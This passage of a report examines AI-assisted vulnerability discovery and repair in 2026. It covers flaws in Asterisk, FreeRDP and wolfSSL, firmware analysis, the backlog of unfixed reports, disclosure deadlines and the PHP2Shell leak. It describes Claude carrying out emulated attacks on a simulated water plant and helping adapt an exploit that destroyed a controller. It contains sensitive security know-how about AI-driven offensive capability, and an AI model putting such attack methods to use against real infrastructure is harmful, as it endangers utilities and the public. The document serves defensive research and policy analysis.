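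OSV's *CVE-2026-55084* (2026) rates this flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. The attacker must be logged in and have access to a particular kind of saved query, which rules out strangers but not a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password. The developers fixed all the affected releases, including the old 2.37, 2.38 and 2.39 series. OSV dates the fixes for those three to 9 June, six weeks before the CVE record appeared.

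**Asterisk** turns an ordinary computer into a telephone exchange, typically for the internal phones of a company or public body. Its flaw is almost the same as the one in the invented pumping station example. The code that handles notices of waiting voicemail reserved 512 bytes for an account name but copied in names of any length. According to Asterisk's *ChangeLog 20.20.1* (2026), a single overlong message from someone who hasn't logged in permanently disables the part of the program that sends and receives call messages. The program itself keeps running, so a technician who checked only for that would see nothing wrong.

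The fix limits the copy to 511 characters, which leaves room for an end marker. The developer Milan Kyselica wrote it on 24 March, though it's unclear whether he was working from Anthropic's report. Asterisk's *Security Advisories* shows that the project published its advisory on 25 June. Release 23.4.1 of Asterisk contains the fix and many others, including one that concerns a 2022 repair missing from a related part of the current code.

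### Remote access and encryption

FreeRDP and wolfSSL are general-purpose programs, but a control room or a device may depend on either.

FreeRDP lets someone operate a Windows computer over a network, for example to support a machine in another building. It is separate code from Microsoft's remote desktop software, so these twelve records don't apply to Microsoft's version. Ten describe memory errors, many in code for extras such as sound and the clipboard. One of these errors lets an outsider corrupt a server's memory before logging in. The other two records describe a way to bypass a server's login and a saved connection file that can run commands on the computer of whoever opens it.

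A search that looks only for crashes can miss the most serious flaws, as the records for the wolfSSL encryption library show. All six vulnerabilities rated critical or high are mistakes in the cryptographic logic, while every memory error is rated medium or low. In one of the six, a function decrypted data without checking the authentication code that reveals tampering, so a program relying on it would accept a message altered in transit.

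Another of the six flaws matters little to a small device. A counter wraps round after about four gigabytes, which lets an attacker forge the code that authenticates a message, but a water-level sensor will never process a message that long.

Anthropic's list of CVE records does not show which of the FreeRDP and wolfSSL flaws have fixes, so an operator has to check each project's advisories.

### Results from closed firmware

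The security company Finite State spent six months using language models to analyse 35 firmware images from routers, industrial controllers, car electronics and small devices without a conventional operating system. After initial triage, the company had 802 suspected flaws that might let an attacker insert commands into a device. It could demonstrate only 68 of them (8.5%) on the manufacturers' compiled code. It had more than 140 working demonstrations in total, including those for memory errors.

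Some of the other 734 suspected flaws may be real but impossible to demonstrate without the physical device, because emulation, which imitates a device's hardware on an ordinary computer, often fails. Some types of processor also have no established testing tools. Finite State sells firmware analysis and announced these figures to promote a conference talk, but it had little reason to stress how many of its findings it could not prove.

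Giving the models hints about which code an attacker could reach had no measurable benefit, though the team had expected it to help. Galea Curmi and Wilde found a similar result with call graphs.

Manufacturers can avoid the problem of compiled code by scanning their own source code. Madugula's *Finding Vulnerabilities at Scale* describes how SonicWall, a firewall maker, uses models alongside conventional scanners on programs with millions of lines. As with TitanCA, the difficult cases are functions whose safety depends on how other functions call them.

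Makers of medical devices seem to have published very little of this kind. Outsiders such as Forescout may fill part of the gap. Forescout, which Anthropic has admitted to one of its access programmes, plans to study medical image printers, as well as routers for building controls and converters that connect older equipment to networks.

### An attack on a simulated water plant

In summer 2025, researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, used Claude Sonnet 4 to attack a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. PNNL runs the simulation for CISA. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes the purpose as adversary emulation, which means imitating a particular attacker or attack to test the defences. The researchers can then change the defences, repeat the attack and measure the difference.

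PNNL built a harness with ready-made tools for acting on computer networks, so that a researcher could describe an attack in plain language and Claude could carry it out. The laboratory estimates that reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of several weeks. In one run, a tool for bypassing a Windows security feature failed, and Claude switched to another known technique.

The test is valuable for planning defences, but it did not involve searching the plant's software for unknown flaws. Even the model's improvised step used a known technique in Windows rather than in a pump controller. The three-hour figure is the laboratory's estimate for a single simulated plant, made with a model that is now well behind the best.

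Anthropic supplied the model and PNNL supplied the plant. Anthropic says that neither could have done the work alone.

### Why there is less to report than for open-source software

Networking stacks, open62541 and Asterisk are much easier to study than most of the equipment they are used with, because they can run in a test environment without a pump or a patient monitor attached.

A researcher who wants to test a protective relay or a hospital scanner must first buy one, and an agent can't make more copies to work on in parallel, as it can with a free download such as Firefox. Nozomi Networks' *AI Just Changed Vulnerability Discovery Forever, But There's a Gap* adds that industrial devices use unusual hardware and specialised protocols, some of them proprietary, so experience with office software is of limited help. Nozomi sells security products for such equipment, so it has an interest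 in stressing the difference, but Finite State ran into the same obstacles with hardware.

Legal risk can also discourage outsiders from reporting what they find, because many commercial licences forbid customers from reverse-engineering the software. Thacker (2026), in *Operation Floodlight*, proposes a US government programme in which trusted reviewers would check reports about critical infrastructure and pass them to the owners under legal protection, and the researchers would be paid. Without such a route, he expects more findings to go unreported or be sold privately.

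Testing can also damage the equipment. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026) reports that Forescout researchers used Claude, with a good deal of human guidance, to adapt an attack from one model of WAGO industrial controller to another, and accidentally destroyed the hardware. When an agent crashes a browser in a container, the harness starts another copy, but a utility could not risk destroying a controller that is running a pump, and few utilities have a spare plant for testing.

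Even a perfect copy of the firmware may not be enough for testing, because its behaviour depends on the attached equipment. If the pumping station's controller started up in an emulator with no tank, it would receive no water level, report a sensor fault and leave the pump off, so the agent would never reach the code it was meant to test. Someone has to write a simulated tank that fills and empties at realistic speeds.

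A flaw can also be impossible to recognise from the code alone. For example, a controller may accept a command to shut a valve within a second. This is harmless on a short pipe, but on a long one the moving water can cause a pressure surge that bursts the pipe. The program does what its author intended in both cases, and its code doesn't include the length of the pipe.

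## Why are most of the reported flaws still unfixed?

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects. The maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports (71%) and fixed 629 of the flaws (12%).

The share of reported flaws that have been fixed is rising, but so is the number still unfixed. On 22 May, Anthropic's dashboard showed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 fixes, or 6%. Since then, the number of unfixed flaws has tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458, because Anthropic's total grew by about 150 flaws a week while maintainers fixed about 23. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the rest, even if nobody reported another flaw.

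### What counts as patched

The share of reported flaws that have been fixed is low partly because fixes take time. If a project takes four months to fix each flaw, it won't yet have fixed any reported in the last four months, even if its maintainers work hard.

But timing can't explain all the unfixed flaws. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of those 1,596 flaws after more than five months. The true share is probably lower, because some of the fixes must be for later reports. It could be somewhat higher if the May total included many duplicates, which Anthropic has since stopped counting.

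Some of the remaining reports will never lead to a fix, because they were wrong or the maintainer decided the bug wasn't worth the effort. Anthropic also counts only the fixes it knows about, so some flaws it lists as unfixed may already be fixed.

Anthropic counts a flaw as patched if a patch landed after Anthropic reported it. The maintainer may have written that patch for another reason, such as someone else's report of the same flaw. The count also doesn't establish that the patch removes the whole flaw or that anyone has installed it. A flaw counts as "acknowledged" after any response from the maintainer, including a rejection.

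### From the inbox to a release

Suppose the free component for reading sensor messages is maintained by one person in her evenings, and she gets a report about the missing length check.

A maintainer first has to read the report, and AI-written reports now run to hundreds of lines, as Stenberg notes in *ignore the slop* (2026). She also has to check whether the flaw is new. Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who asked for them. The November dashboard lists only 3,225 direct reports, after Anthropic removed duplicates and withdrawn findings. The two figures may not cover exactly the same reports, but the drop suggests that maintainers read many that were duplicates or were later withdrawn.

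Next she tries to reproduce the problem, which requires the right software version and settings. A working demonstration helps a lot. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation says in Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) that a report with a real exploit attached is "basically job done for an engineer". Without one, a failed attempt could mean that the flaw doesn't exist or that the test didn't run properly.

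Then she judges the severity, which depends on whether the sensors send their messages over a cable in a locked cabinet or over the internet. She may not know which, because she doesn't know who uses her component.

A fix has to remove the cause of the flaw. A maintainer could reject long messages in the function that receives them from the network, but if a second function also passes messages to the copying code, the flaw is still there. Many of the 45 reports that curl received from Anthropic's scanner in November included a suggested patch. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, found a few of these almost exactly right, but more often a person had to analyse the report and write the fix. When he described the batch, 11 of the bugs were still open, and the team had not yet looked at 23 ordinary bugs that came in the same email.

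A fix must also not break anything else. curl runs on more than 110 operating systems and 28 processor architectures, so a change that works on a developer's laptop can still fail on another device, such as a printer.

The maintainer then fixes the older versions. She works out when the mistake entered the code to learn which releases contain it, then adapts the fix to each one she still supports, since the surrounding code may have changed. The DHIS2 developers did this for three old series of their health software. A utility may care more about these fixes than about the one for the newest version, because its equipment often runs an older version.

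The last step is often waiting for a release. curl collects security fixes for its next scheduled release, so the fix for the flaw that Mythos Preview found in early May was due in late June. In October, 22 fixes were waiting. Stenberg explained in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) that the team had brought the release forward by a few weeks, to 14 October, because one of the flaws was significant. Each confirmed vulnerability also needs an advisory that explains it to users.

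### More than one report a day

By late spring 2026, curl was averaging more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg, already used to 50-hour weeks, wrote that he spent almost all his days on the reports and that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time. The team tries to handle reports as fast as they arrive, because leaving possible security problems unread is stressful, and this work takes priority over everything else in the project.

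curl is better off than many projects, since paying customers allow some of its developers to work on it full-time. If the maintainer of the sensor component got one report a day and spent two hours checking each, she would need 14 hours a week before writing a single fix.

Maintainers of other projects describe the same strain. Aspen Digital, a US policy group, says several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they lacked the capacity to design fixes. A maintainer quoted by Trail of Bits calls the findings accurate and in depth, and says it will take a while to get through them all.

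### Does the route matter?

Lbath and colleagues compared the share of reports that owners fixed in several programmes, some of which predate AI-based searching. The programmes included OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, and syzbot, which automatically fuzzes the Linux kernel and reports the crashes.

| Programme | Route | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, to 2021 | Part of the owner's own workflow | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
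| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | Selected reports | 376 | 93% |
| Big Sleep | Selected reports | 87 | 94% |
| syzbot, 2019–2023 | Bulk reports | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
| Patch the Planet | Bulk reports with engineers' help | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after review by a firm | Bulk reports | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | Bulk reports | 3,216 | 5% |

The table suggests that maintainers fix reports that arrive in small, careful batches and ignore the rest, but it doesn't prove this because the programmes differ in too many other ways. The syzbot figure does show that low fix rates for bulk reports predate language models.

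The age of the reports alone can produce a large gap in fix rates. Suppose two projects fix every report after exactly 120 days. The first received all its reports six months ago and has fixed 100% of them, while the second received half of its reports last month and has fixed at most 50%. Big Sleep has been reporting flaws since 2024, and most of Anthropic's reports are from the past few months.

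The programmes also differ in which flaws they report and to whom. Project Zero and Big Sleep pick important flaws, which owners have more reason to fix, and many of Project Zero's reports go to large companies with security departments. Selecting flaws doesn't guarantee that they get fixed, though. FuzzingBrain, a smaller effort that Lbath and colleagues put in the same group as Big Sleep, got fixes for 36 of its 62 reports (58%).

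The fairest comparison in the table is between Anthropic's two routes, because Anthropic's models found all of those flaws. It is still imperfect, because the outside firms get the most serious-looking findings first and the direct reports include more false ones. To isolate the effect of review, Anthropic would have to take similar findings from the same projects and randomly choose which ones a firm checks before the maintainer sees them.

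### How long a fix takes

The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which buys vulnerability reports from researchers and passes them to vendors, publishes the date it reported each flaw and the date it released the advisory. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of ZDI's 14,738 advisories. Among cases with a fix, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the most recent quarter is 148 days, but that figure covers only six weeks and 28 fixed cases.

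These records show little sign that the large number of reports has slowed vendors down, but they are a poor test of it. None of the sampled advisories credits an AI system. ZDI's 120-day deadline also encourages vendors to finish shortly before it. And the median covers only flaws that were fixed. If a vendor repaired ten flaws in 100 days each and ignored ninety others, its median would still be 100 days.

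Google's Chrome team has become a little faster at fixing flaws reported by outsiders. The median time was 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. For reports that name an AI system as the finder, the median was 16 to 26 days. These reports may be more urgent or come with better proof, but we can't tell which from the dates alone.

### What has helped maintainers?

Anthropic now times its reports according to their severity and how many reports a project already has to handle. This eases the load on maintainers but moves the backlog to an earlier stage, before flaws are reported. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after this check. Some of the other 4,147 are duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that many are real bugs it has not yet reported for lack of capacity.

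Two bounty programmes, run by Google and GitHub, now require proof with each report. Maintainers like getting proof, but Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of whether requiring it reduces maintainers' workload.

curl has changed its own rules several times. After it stopped paying bounties in February, it accepted no security reports at all from 1 July to 3 August, according to Pinggy's *curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026). The company's blog post presents the break as a defence against worthless AI reports, but by then curl's problem was the number of good ones. A break lets people rest, but it does not reduce the number of flaws waiting to be found. Since the autumn, curl has also handled many reports in public, so that anyone can help assess them or propose a fix.

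A further step is to pay outsiders to do the work, as in Patch the Planet, where the engineers who check the findings also write patches. Trail of Bits reported that maintainers had accepted 37 patches after the first week, some of which added tests and security tools instead of repairing flaws. By early November its dashboard listed 2,055 issues. The engineers had written patches for 679 of them, and maintainers had accepted 472 and were still considering 207. Although the programme exists to supply patches, two thirds of the issues had none, so maintainers are not the main obstacle here.

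The grants so far are small relative to the task. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* lists $2.5 million from Anthropic for two open-source security organisations, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation. At $150 an hour, the $4 million would buy about 26,700 hours of an engineer's time, or six hours for each of the 4,458 unfixed flaws, if the recipients spent it on nothing else. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced an additional $35 million fund for open-source security in August. Anthropic has also promised up to $100 million in usage credits, but these pay for running models, not for maintainers' time. Stenberg would like companies that depend on curl to buy support contracts so that the project could hire more developers, but he doesn't expect many to do so.

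### A scanner that skips human review

In October 2026, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, the free service that sent curl its 45 reports. No person reviews the results before maintainers get them. According to Infobae, Anthropic left out human review because it had become the bottleneck.

Maintainers can tell the scanner which inputs an attacker might control, how to rate severity and what kind of patches they want. They can also pause the reports or leave the service. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic intends the service for teams that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws and have time for more, which rules out the sensor component's maintainer. Unchecked findings have no fixed publication deadline.

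Before the launch, professional testers examined 97 findings from an early version, all rated high or critical. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but already known, and one was wrong. curl's batch of 45 findings was much less useful. It contained five minor vulnerabilities, and the scanner had rated 44 of the findings as low severity, unlike those the testers examined. Stenberg says the team may reconsider taking part if this continues. A setting that holds back low-severity reports would probably help curl more than making the scanner more accurate.

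OSS Scanner moves the work of checking from hired reviewers to maintainers, who know their code better and can reject a misunderstanding faster but have other things to do.

### Patches written by models

An agent that writes patches works much like one that searches for flaws. It receives the report and the input that triggers the flaw, reproduces the crash, traces it to its cause and edits the code. It then compiles the program, tries the same input and runs the project's tests. A second agent may review the patch before a person sees it.

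A patch can pass all of these checks and still be wrong. Suppose the agent gets the 200-character sensor message and adds a line that rejects any message longer than 100 characters. That message no longer causes a crash, and the existing tests pass because real sensors never send more than 16 characters. But a 17-character message still overruns the memory. Another agent might shorten every message to 15 characters, which prevents the overrun but cuts the last digit off the longest readings. If no test uses a 16-character reading, nobody notices until an operator sees a water level of 12 centimetres instead of 120.

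Better checks would include testing messages of exactly 16 and 17 characters, comparing the old and new versions on ordinary readings, and having an agent try to attack the repaired program, but someone still has to decide what the program is supposed to do.

Google's CodeMender showed early on that maintainers would accept AI-written patches. By October 2025 it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, after testing whether each one removed the cause of the flaw and whether it broke anything. Google's count leaves out failed patches, so it can't be used to work out a success rate. Lbath and colleagues cite a benchmark of known flaws on which GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 81 to 84%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, fixed 80%. They also cite a report in which the security company 1Password calls many AI patches for complex new flaws "fix-like artifacts with embedded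 defects".

Automatic checking can catch many of the bad patches. Suppose that 80 of 100 patches are good and that a model checks them with 85% accuracy, as one model did on a benchmark. If it is equally accurate on good and bad patches, it would pass 68 good patches and 3 bad ones, reducing the share of bad patches from 20% to about 4%. It would also reject 12 good patches. Real checkers may do worse, because the model that reviews a patch can misunderstand the flaw in the same way as the model that wrote it.

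Models may be better suited to porting fixes to older versions of software than to writing new ones, because porting starts from a correct fix. Linux maintainers merged every patch that one agent, PortGPT, submitted for older versions of the kernel.

The largest test of repair so far is OpenAI's Defense Factory. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes how more than 250 people used agents to search and repair the company's own systems, covering over 100 service areas. Agents wrote all the patches and tested them against running copies of the services. The process took a lot of preparation:

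- Agents needed an inventory of the systems and of who owned each one. After some work, teams accepted 90.6% of the findings that the agents assigned to them.
- Agents identified 37% of the findings as duplicates.
- Agents reproduced 19.5% of the findings on running software, and the rate of false alarms after this test was 0.81%.

The low rollback rate of 0.53% doesn't rule out incomplete fixes. The sensor patch with the 100-character limit breaks nothing, so nobody would have rolled it back. OpenAI also found that some fixes its engineers had merged had not yet reached all running systems. People review the consequential changes and check the deployed fixes separately.

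Other owners report similar speed. The financial technology company Ramp fixed about 100 issues in six days, with people reviewing every patch, according to an OpenAI guide for other companies. SecurityWeek reported in June that human reviewers had confirmed more than 70,000 fixes from OpenAI's Codex Security product. None of these counts includes a later check of whether the flaws were gone.

At curl, people and models review each other's work. Stenberg considers human reviewers much better overall and won't merge anything without a person's approval. But in complicated changes, the AI reviewers often find another problem or two after the human reviewers have no more objections.

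### Is finding flaws still the limit?

Anthropic wrote in May that the bottleneck was people's capacity to check and report flaws and to design and deploy patches. Aspen Digital agrees that finding flaws is no longer the constraint, while Lbath and colleagues say only that it may not be the constraint.

For widely used open-source software, the claim is mostly right. Besides the 4,458 unfixed flaws, Anthropic has thousands of confirmed findings that it hasn't reported and 31,590 candidates that no outside firm has reviewed. Another thousand candidates would lead to very few extra fixes this year. Lbath and colleagues therefore advise funders to pay for review, patches and ports to older versions before paying for more searching, though nobody has tested this advice.

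Searching for more flaws can still be worthwhile if it finds one worse than those already waiting to be fixed. The serious curl flaw that Anthropic reported in September deserved attention ahead of dozens of trivial ones, but nobody could prioritize it until someone had found it.

The claim that repair capacity is the limit applies less well to companies that scan their own code. Microsoft, Mozilla and Google's Chrome team released many times more fixes once they had better tools for finding flaws. If repair capacity had been the limit, the new findings would have piled up. Some may have piled up unseen, since companies rarely publish their unfixed flaws. But these companies have advantages that volunteers lack, including salaried engineers, test systems and the authority to decide what gets fixed first.

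Finding flaws is probably still a large part of the problem for pump controllers and bedside monitors. Few outsiders have searched these devices' code, and Forescout's harness missed most of the known flaws in their networking software.

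## How long should a flaw be kept secret?

Until a fix exists, users are safe mainly because attackers don't know about the flaw. In early November 2026, this was true of 4,458 flaws that Anthropic had reported but maintainers had not yet fixed. Whoever finds a flaw has to decide how long to keep it secret. That month, Google and Anthropic both decided that the usual 90 days was too long.

### The bargain behind the 90 days

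Suppose a researcher finds the missing length check in the free component for reading sensor messages. She could publish it the same day, a practice called full disclosure. Utilities could then block long messages immediately, and the maintainer would have to fix the flaw quickly, but attackers would learn about it too. The main argument for full disclosure, which Google (2010) gave in a blog post, is that attackers may already be using the flaw, and people who know about it can protect themselves right away.

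She could also tell only the maintainer and stay silent until there is a fix. Nobody else would learn of the flaw from her, but a busy maintainer would have little reason to prioritize fixing it, and the flaw could stay in all four services for years.

Coordinated disclosure with a deadline is a compromise. The maintainer gets what the PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) calls a "head start", and the finder's promise to publish is a reason to use it. The guide also tells maintainers that they decide on the timeline, but a finder with a fixed deadline will publish whether or not they agree.

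From 2021 until November 2026, Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gave vendors up to 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 to install the fix before Project Zero published the details. Vendors got only seven days if attackers were already using the flaw. Keeping a flaw secret for up to 120 days is safe only if other people rarely rediscover it in that time.

### How likely is a second finder?

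Let p be the chance that somebody else finds a given flaw within a year. The chance that nobody does is 1 − p. If the risk is the same every day, the chance that nobody finds it within T days is (1 − p)^(T/365). The chance of rediscovery within T days is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^(T/365)

The first row of the table uses the older estimate of 5.7% a year. The other two rows are only illustrations.

| Yearly chance p | 30 days | 45 days | 60 days | 90 days |
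|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 8.2% | 10.8% | 15.7% |
| 90% | 17% | 25% | 32% | 43% |

Under the older estimate, somebody would rediscover about 64 of Anthropic's 4,458 unfixed flaws within 90 days. If the rediscovery rate were 90% a year, the number would be more than 1,900.

The real risk varies over time, and probably jumps when a stronger model comes out and many people try it on the same code. The second finder may also be a researcher who reports the flaw privately, in which case the maintainer just gets a duplicate report. Anthropic wrote in November that it was seeing "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery", which means that p has gone up but doesn't show how far.

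Even if attackers are likely to find a flaw on their own, a short deadline helps only if it makes maintainers fix the flaw faster. If it is still unfixed on day 30, publishing it reveals it to every attacker, whereas none of them might find it if it stayed secret for another 60 days.

Suppose a maintainer would take 80 days to fix a flaw under a 90-day deadline but could do it in 28 days under a 30-day one. At p = 90%, the shorter deadline cuts the chance that someone else finds the flaw before the fix from 39.6% to 16.2%. If she can't speed up, the flaw is public for 50 days before her fix. Under these assumptions, the shorter deadline reduces the number of flaws that become known before they are fixed only if at least 72% of maintainers meet it. At p = 5.7%, more than 99% would have to. This calculation treats a quiet rediscovery and a public announcement as equally bad, which they aren't,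 but it shows how much the choice of deadline depends on p, which nobody knows well.

### The deadlines from 2027

Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* describes the new rules Project Zero announced on 13 November. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* contains the rules Anthropic announced three days later.

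| | Anthropic, for flaws reported from 1 January 2027 | Google Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | 90 days now, 60 from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 |
| Extension | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress | None |
| Extra time after a patch | Usually 30 days before the full technical details | None |
| Dispute over severity | Anthropic usually accepts the maintainer's rating | Makes no difference to the date |
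| Attackers already using the flaw | 7 days, with up to 7 more | A separate Google policy applies |

Suppose a maker of substation equipment releases a patch 28 days after the report. Under its 2028 rule, Project Zero would publish two days later, while Anthropic would normally hold back the full details until day 58. The extra month could matter to a power company waiting for a planned outage to install the patch. Project Zero thinks the delay helps little, because attackers can work out the flaw from the patch itself, and fears that it gives users a false sense of secrecy.

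Project Zero also has a practical reason for dropping its special cases. It now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Its researchers often needed several exchanges with a vendor to agree on whether a flaw was fixed, and they no longer have time for that. They will still track fixes, but fixes won't affect the publication date.

Project Zero argues that attackers are no more likely to find a serious flaw than a minor one, and that the serious flaw just does more damage if they find it. That is a fair point about the chance of discovery, but damage matters too. A maintainer with ten reports and time to fix five should fix the worst five first, and Anthropic's longer deadline for minor flaws makes this easier.

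Unlike Project Zero, Anthropic makes an exception for critical infrastructure. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic will agree on a timeline with the vendor when a fix is hard to deploy, as it is in these systems, or requires a change to a technical standard. It has set no maximum for these cases, so flaws in pump controllers, for example, may stay secret much longer than 30 days. Project Zero may give extra time for hardware flaws, as it did for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

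The new 30-day deadline doesn't apply to OSS Scanner's unreviewed findings or to the existing backlog. Anthropic is keeping the old 90-day deadline for reports already under way, and has given maintainers 30 more days for high and critical flaws that had already passed it.

By contrast, OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (June 2025) introduced a policy with no default deadline, although the company may still publish when it sees a public interest. OpenAI expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, that would take longer to fix. Anthropic and Google also expect more bugs, but they worry more about who else will find them. There was less reason to worry about that when OpenAI introduced its policy, before the models of 2026.

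The Linux kernel project has the strictest rule and treats flaws found with AI as public from the start. In the formula, this means assuming that somebody else will find the flaw almost at once.

### The objections

Before setting its schedule, Project Zero consulted the vendors to which it reports the most flaws. They feared that a sudden change would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers. They also worried that a strict deadline could make them fix flaws reported by Project Zero before more severe ones reported by others, and that vendors with no hope of meeting it might stop trying. Project Zero decided to introduce the 30 days in stages to address the first concern. This does little to stop vendors from fixing less severe flaws first, since a deadline that ignores severity will still compete with more urgent work in 2028.

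Security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, thinks maintainers will "burn out and give up". Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteer projects already meet the new 30-day deadline. They took no more than 30 days to fix each flaw her team reported in 2026, except for one that took 31.

Silvanovich's figure is the best evidence that 30 days is possible, but it comes from a team that sends only serious flaws with good proof. It shows that volunteers can fix a small number of important flaws quickly, and Hutchins is worried about what happens when there are hundreds. Maintainers had fixed just 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November. The typical vendor that receives reports through the Zero Day Initiative takes more than three months to fix a flaw.

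Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys told Infosecurity Magazine that the vendors' objection was fair, but the alternative was "letting attackers set the deadline". Whether he is right depends on how often attackers find these flaws during the 90 days. Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change so far in the time from a flaw's disclosure to the first attack, but public records contain little about flaws that attackers find and keep secret.

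### Ten weeks with a secret flaw in PHP

PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers of about 70% of websites. It also runs the management pages of many network appliances and embedded devices. On 21 October 2026, its developers released fixes for two critical flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell. Several competing companies had kept the flaws secret since August.

The first signs of the flaw appeared in 2024, when a developer noticed a problem while working through the results of an outside security audit, according to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026), which draws on the PHP project's own account. When PHP ran out of the memory allowed for a request, it could stop with its internal data half prepared and later treat that data as valid. Nobody knew how to attack this, and every proposed repair had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs. The work stalled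 because the developers couldn't agree on a repair.

Mihail Kirov, formerly of the security company Quarkslab, gave CNBC a slightly different account, Hindustan Times reports. He said that his team found a flaw with the same cause two years ago and that somebody alerted the PHP Foundation. In both accounts, no fix followed. The Foundation, which pays for much of PHP's development, later called the delay a "structural failure".

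On 30 July 2026, Calif, which later found the Java flaw, began auditing PHP at the Foundation's request, as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet. Calif reported on 11 August that an outsider could use the 2024 problem to run code on a server. OpenAI identified the same cause that day. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported another route on 24 August, and OpenAI reported one more on 18 September.

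Wiz found the problem by accident. According to UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*, which retells a TIME report, the researcher Sagi Tzadik had asked an agent whether a weakness in the website software WordPress also affected Drupal, a rival product. Eight hours later, the agent reported that Drupal wasn't affected but that something was wrong with PHP. Tzadik first assumed the model had made a mistake.

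These finds weren't fully independent, so they are weaker evidence for a high p than they seem. Calif was working with OpenAI and used its GPT-5.6 Sol model. Information Age (2026) reports that Wiz used the same model, along with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and its own agent. The case suggests that anyone with access to such a model could have found the flaw that summer. But we can't estimate p from it, because nobody writes about the flaws that only one person finds.

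About 15 people from the companies and the PHP project then worked on the repair, in almost daily contact and without a contract. OpenAI said the repair took two months because it required major changes to PHP's core (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, 2026).

### The leak

The release was due on 22 October at 14:00 UTC. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives the PHP Foundation's account of what happened instead:

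- **20 October, about 15:00:** The two CVE numbers appeared on forums and social media, with false claims about the severity and timing but no technical details.
- **19:30:** The PHP project announced the coming fixes and moved the release forward by a day.
- **About 20:00:** Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit at work. It took the video down, but copies kept circulating.
- **21 October, 07:41:** Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-made software packages, released versions containing the fixes.
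- **14:00:** The PHP project released the fixes to everyone.

One of the first people to post the numbers was a self-employed consultant with no connection to the companies. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that he apologised and said his contact had told him there was no embargo. The secret got out without a break-in, because somebody had passed on the warning without the embargo attached to it.

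The participants disagree most about Chainguard. The PHP Foundation says the company ignored weeks of joint work and gave attackers a repaired version to study more than six hours before most users could install one. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, apologised but defended the early release. 24 Chasa's *Изкуственият интелект откри критичен пропуск в програмния език PHP*, which relays an interview with Politico, reports that he believed attackers were already trying to use the flaws. Others involved dispute this, and Lorenc concedes that it's unclear how much evidence would justify breaking an embargo.

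A protective measure can also reveal a flaw. Cloudflare switched on firewall rules against the attack about nine hours before the announcement, including for customers on its free plan. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* criticises an unnamed vendor for doing something similar, because attackers can test which requests a rule blocks and work out what attack it is meant to stop. Fastly competes with Cloudflare, but the argument is sound. The rule protects one company's customers while giving attackers a hint about how to attack everyone else.

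Shortly before the release, the US National Security Agency told organisations to install the updates immediately or take their servers offline. Many took them offline. Information Age found several Australian government sites unavailable, and the country's cybersecurity agency said the outage might affect its own site. In Britain, 32 government services went offline, mostly as a precaution, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. For most of the public, these shutdowns were the main effect of the flaws.

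### Did the attacks work?

Cloudflare counted thousands of attack attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions. But an attempt takes almost no effort, and most of the early attack programs didn't work.

On the day of the release, Elizabeth Barron, the PHP Foundation's director, said there was no evidence that any of the exploits in public circulation worked. Yet researchers at the security company Tolmo built a working one in less than 24 hours. Barron may still have been right about the public exploits, but that didn't mean people who hadn't updated were safe.

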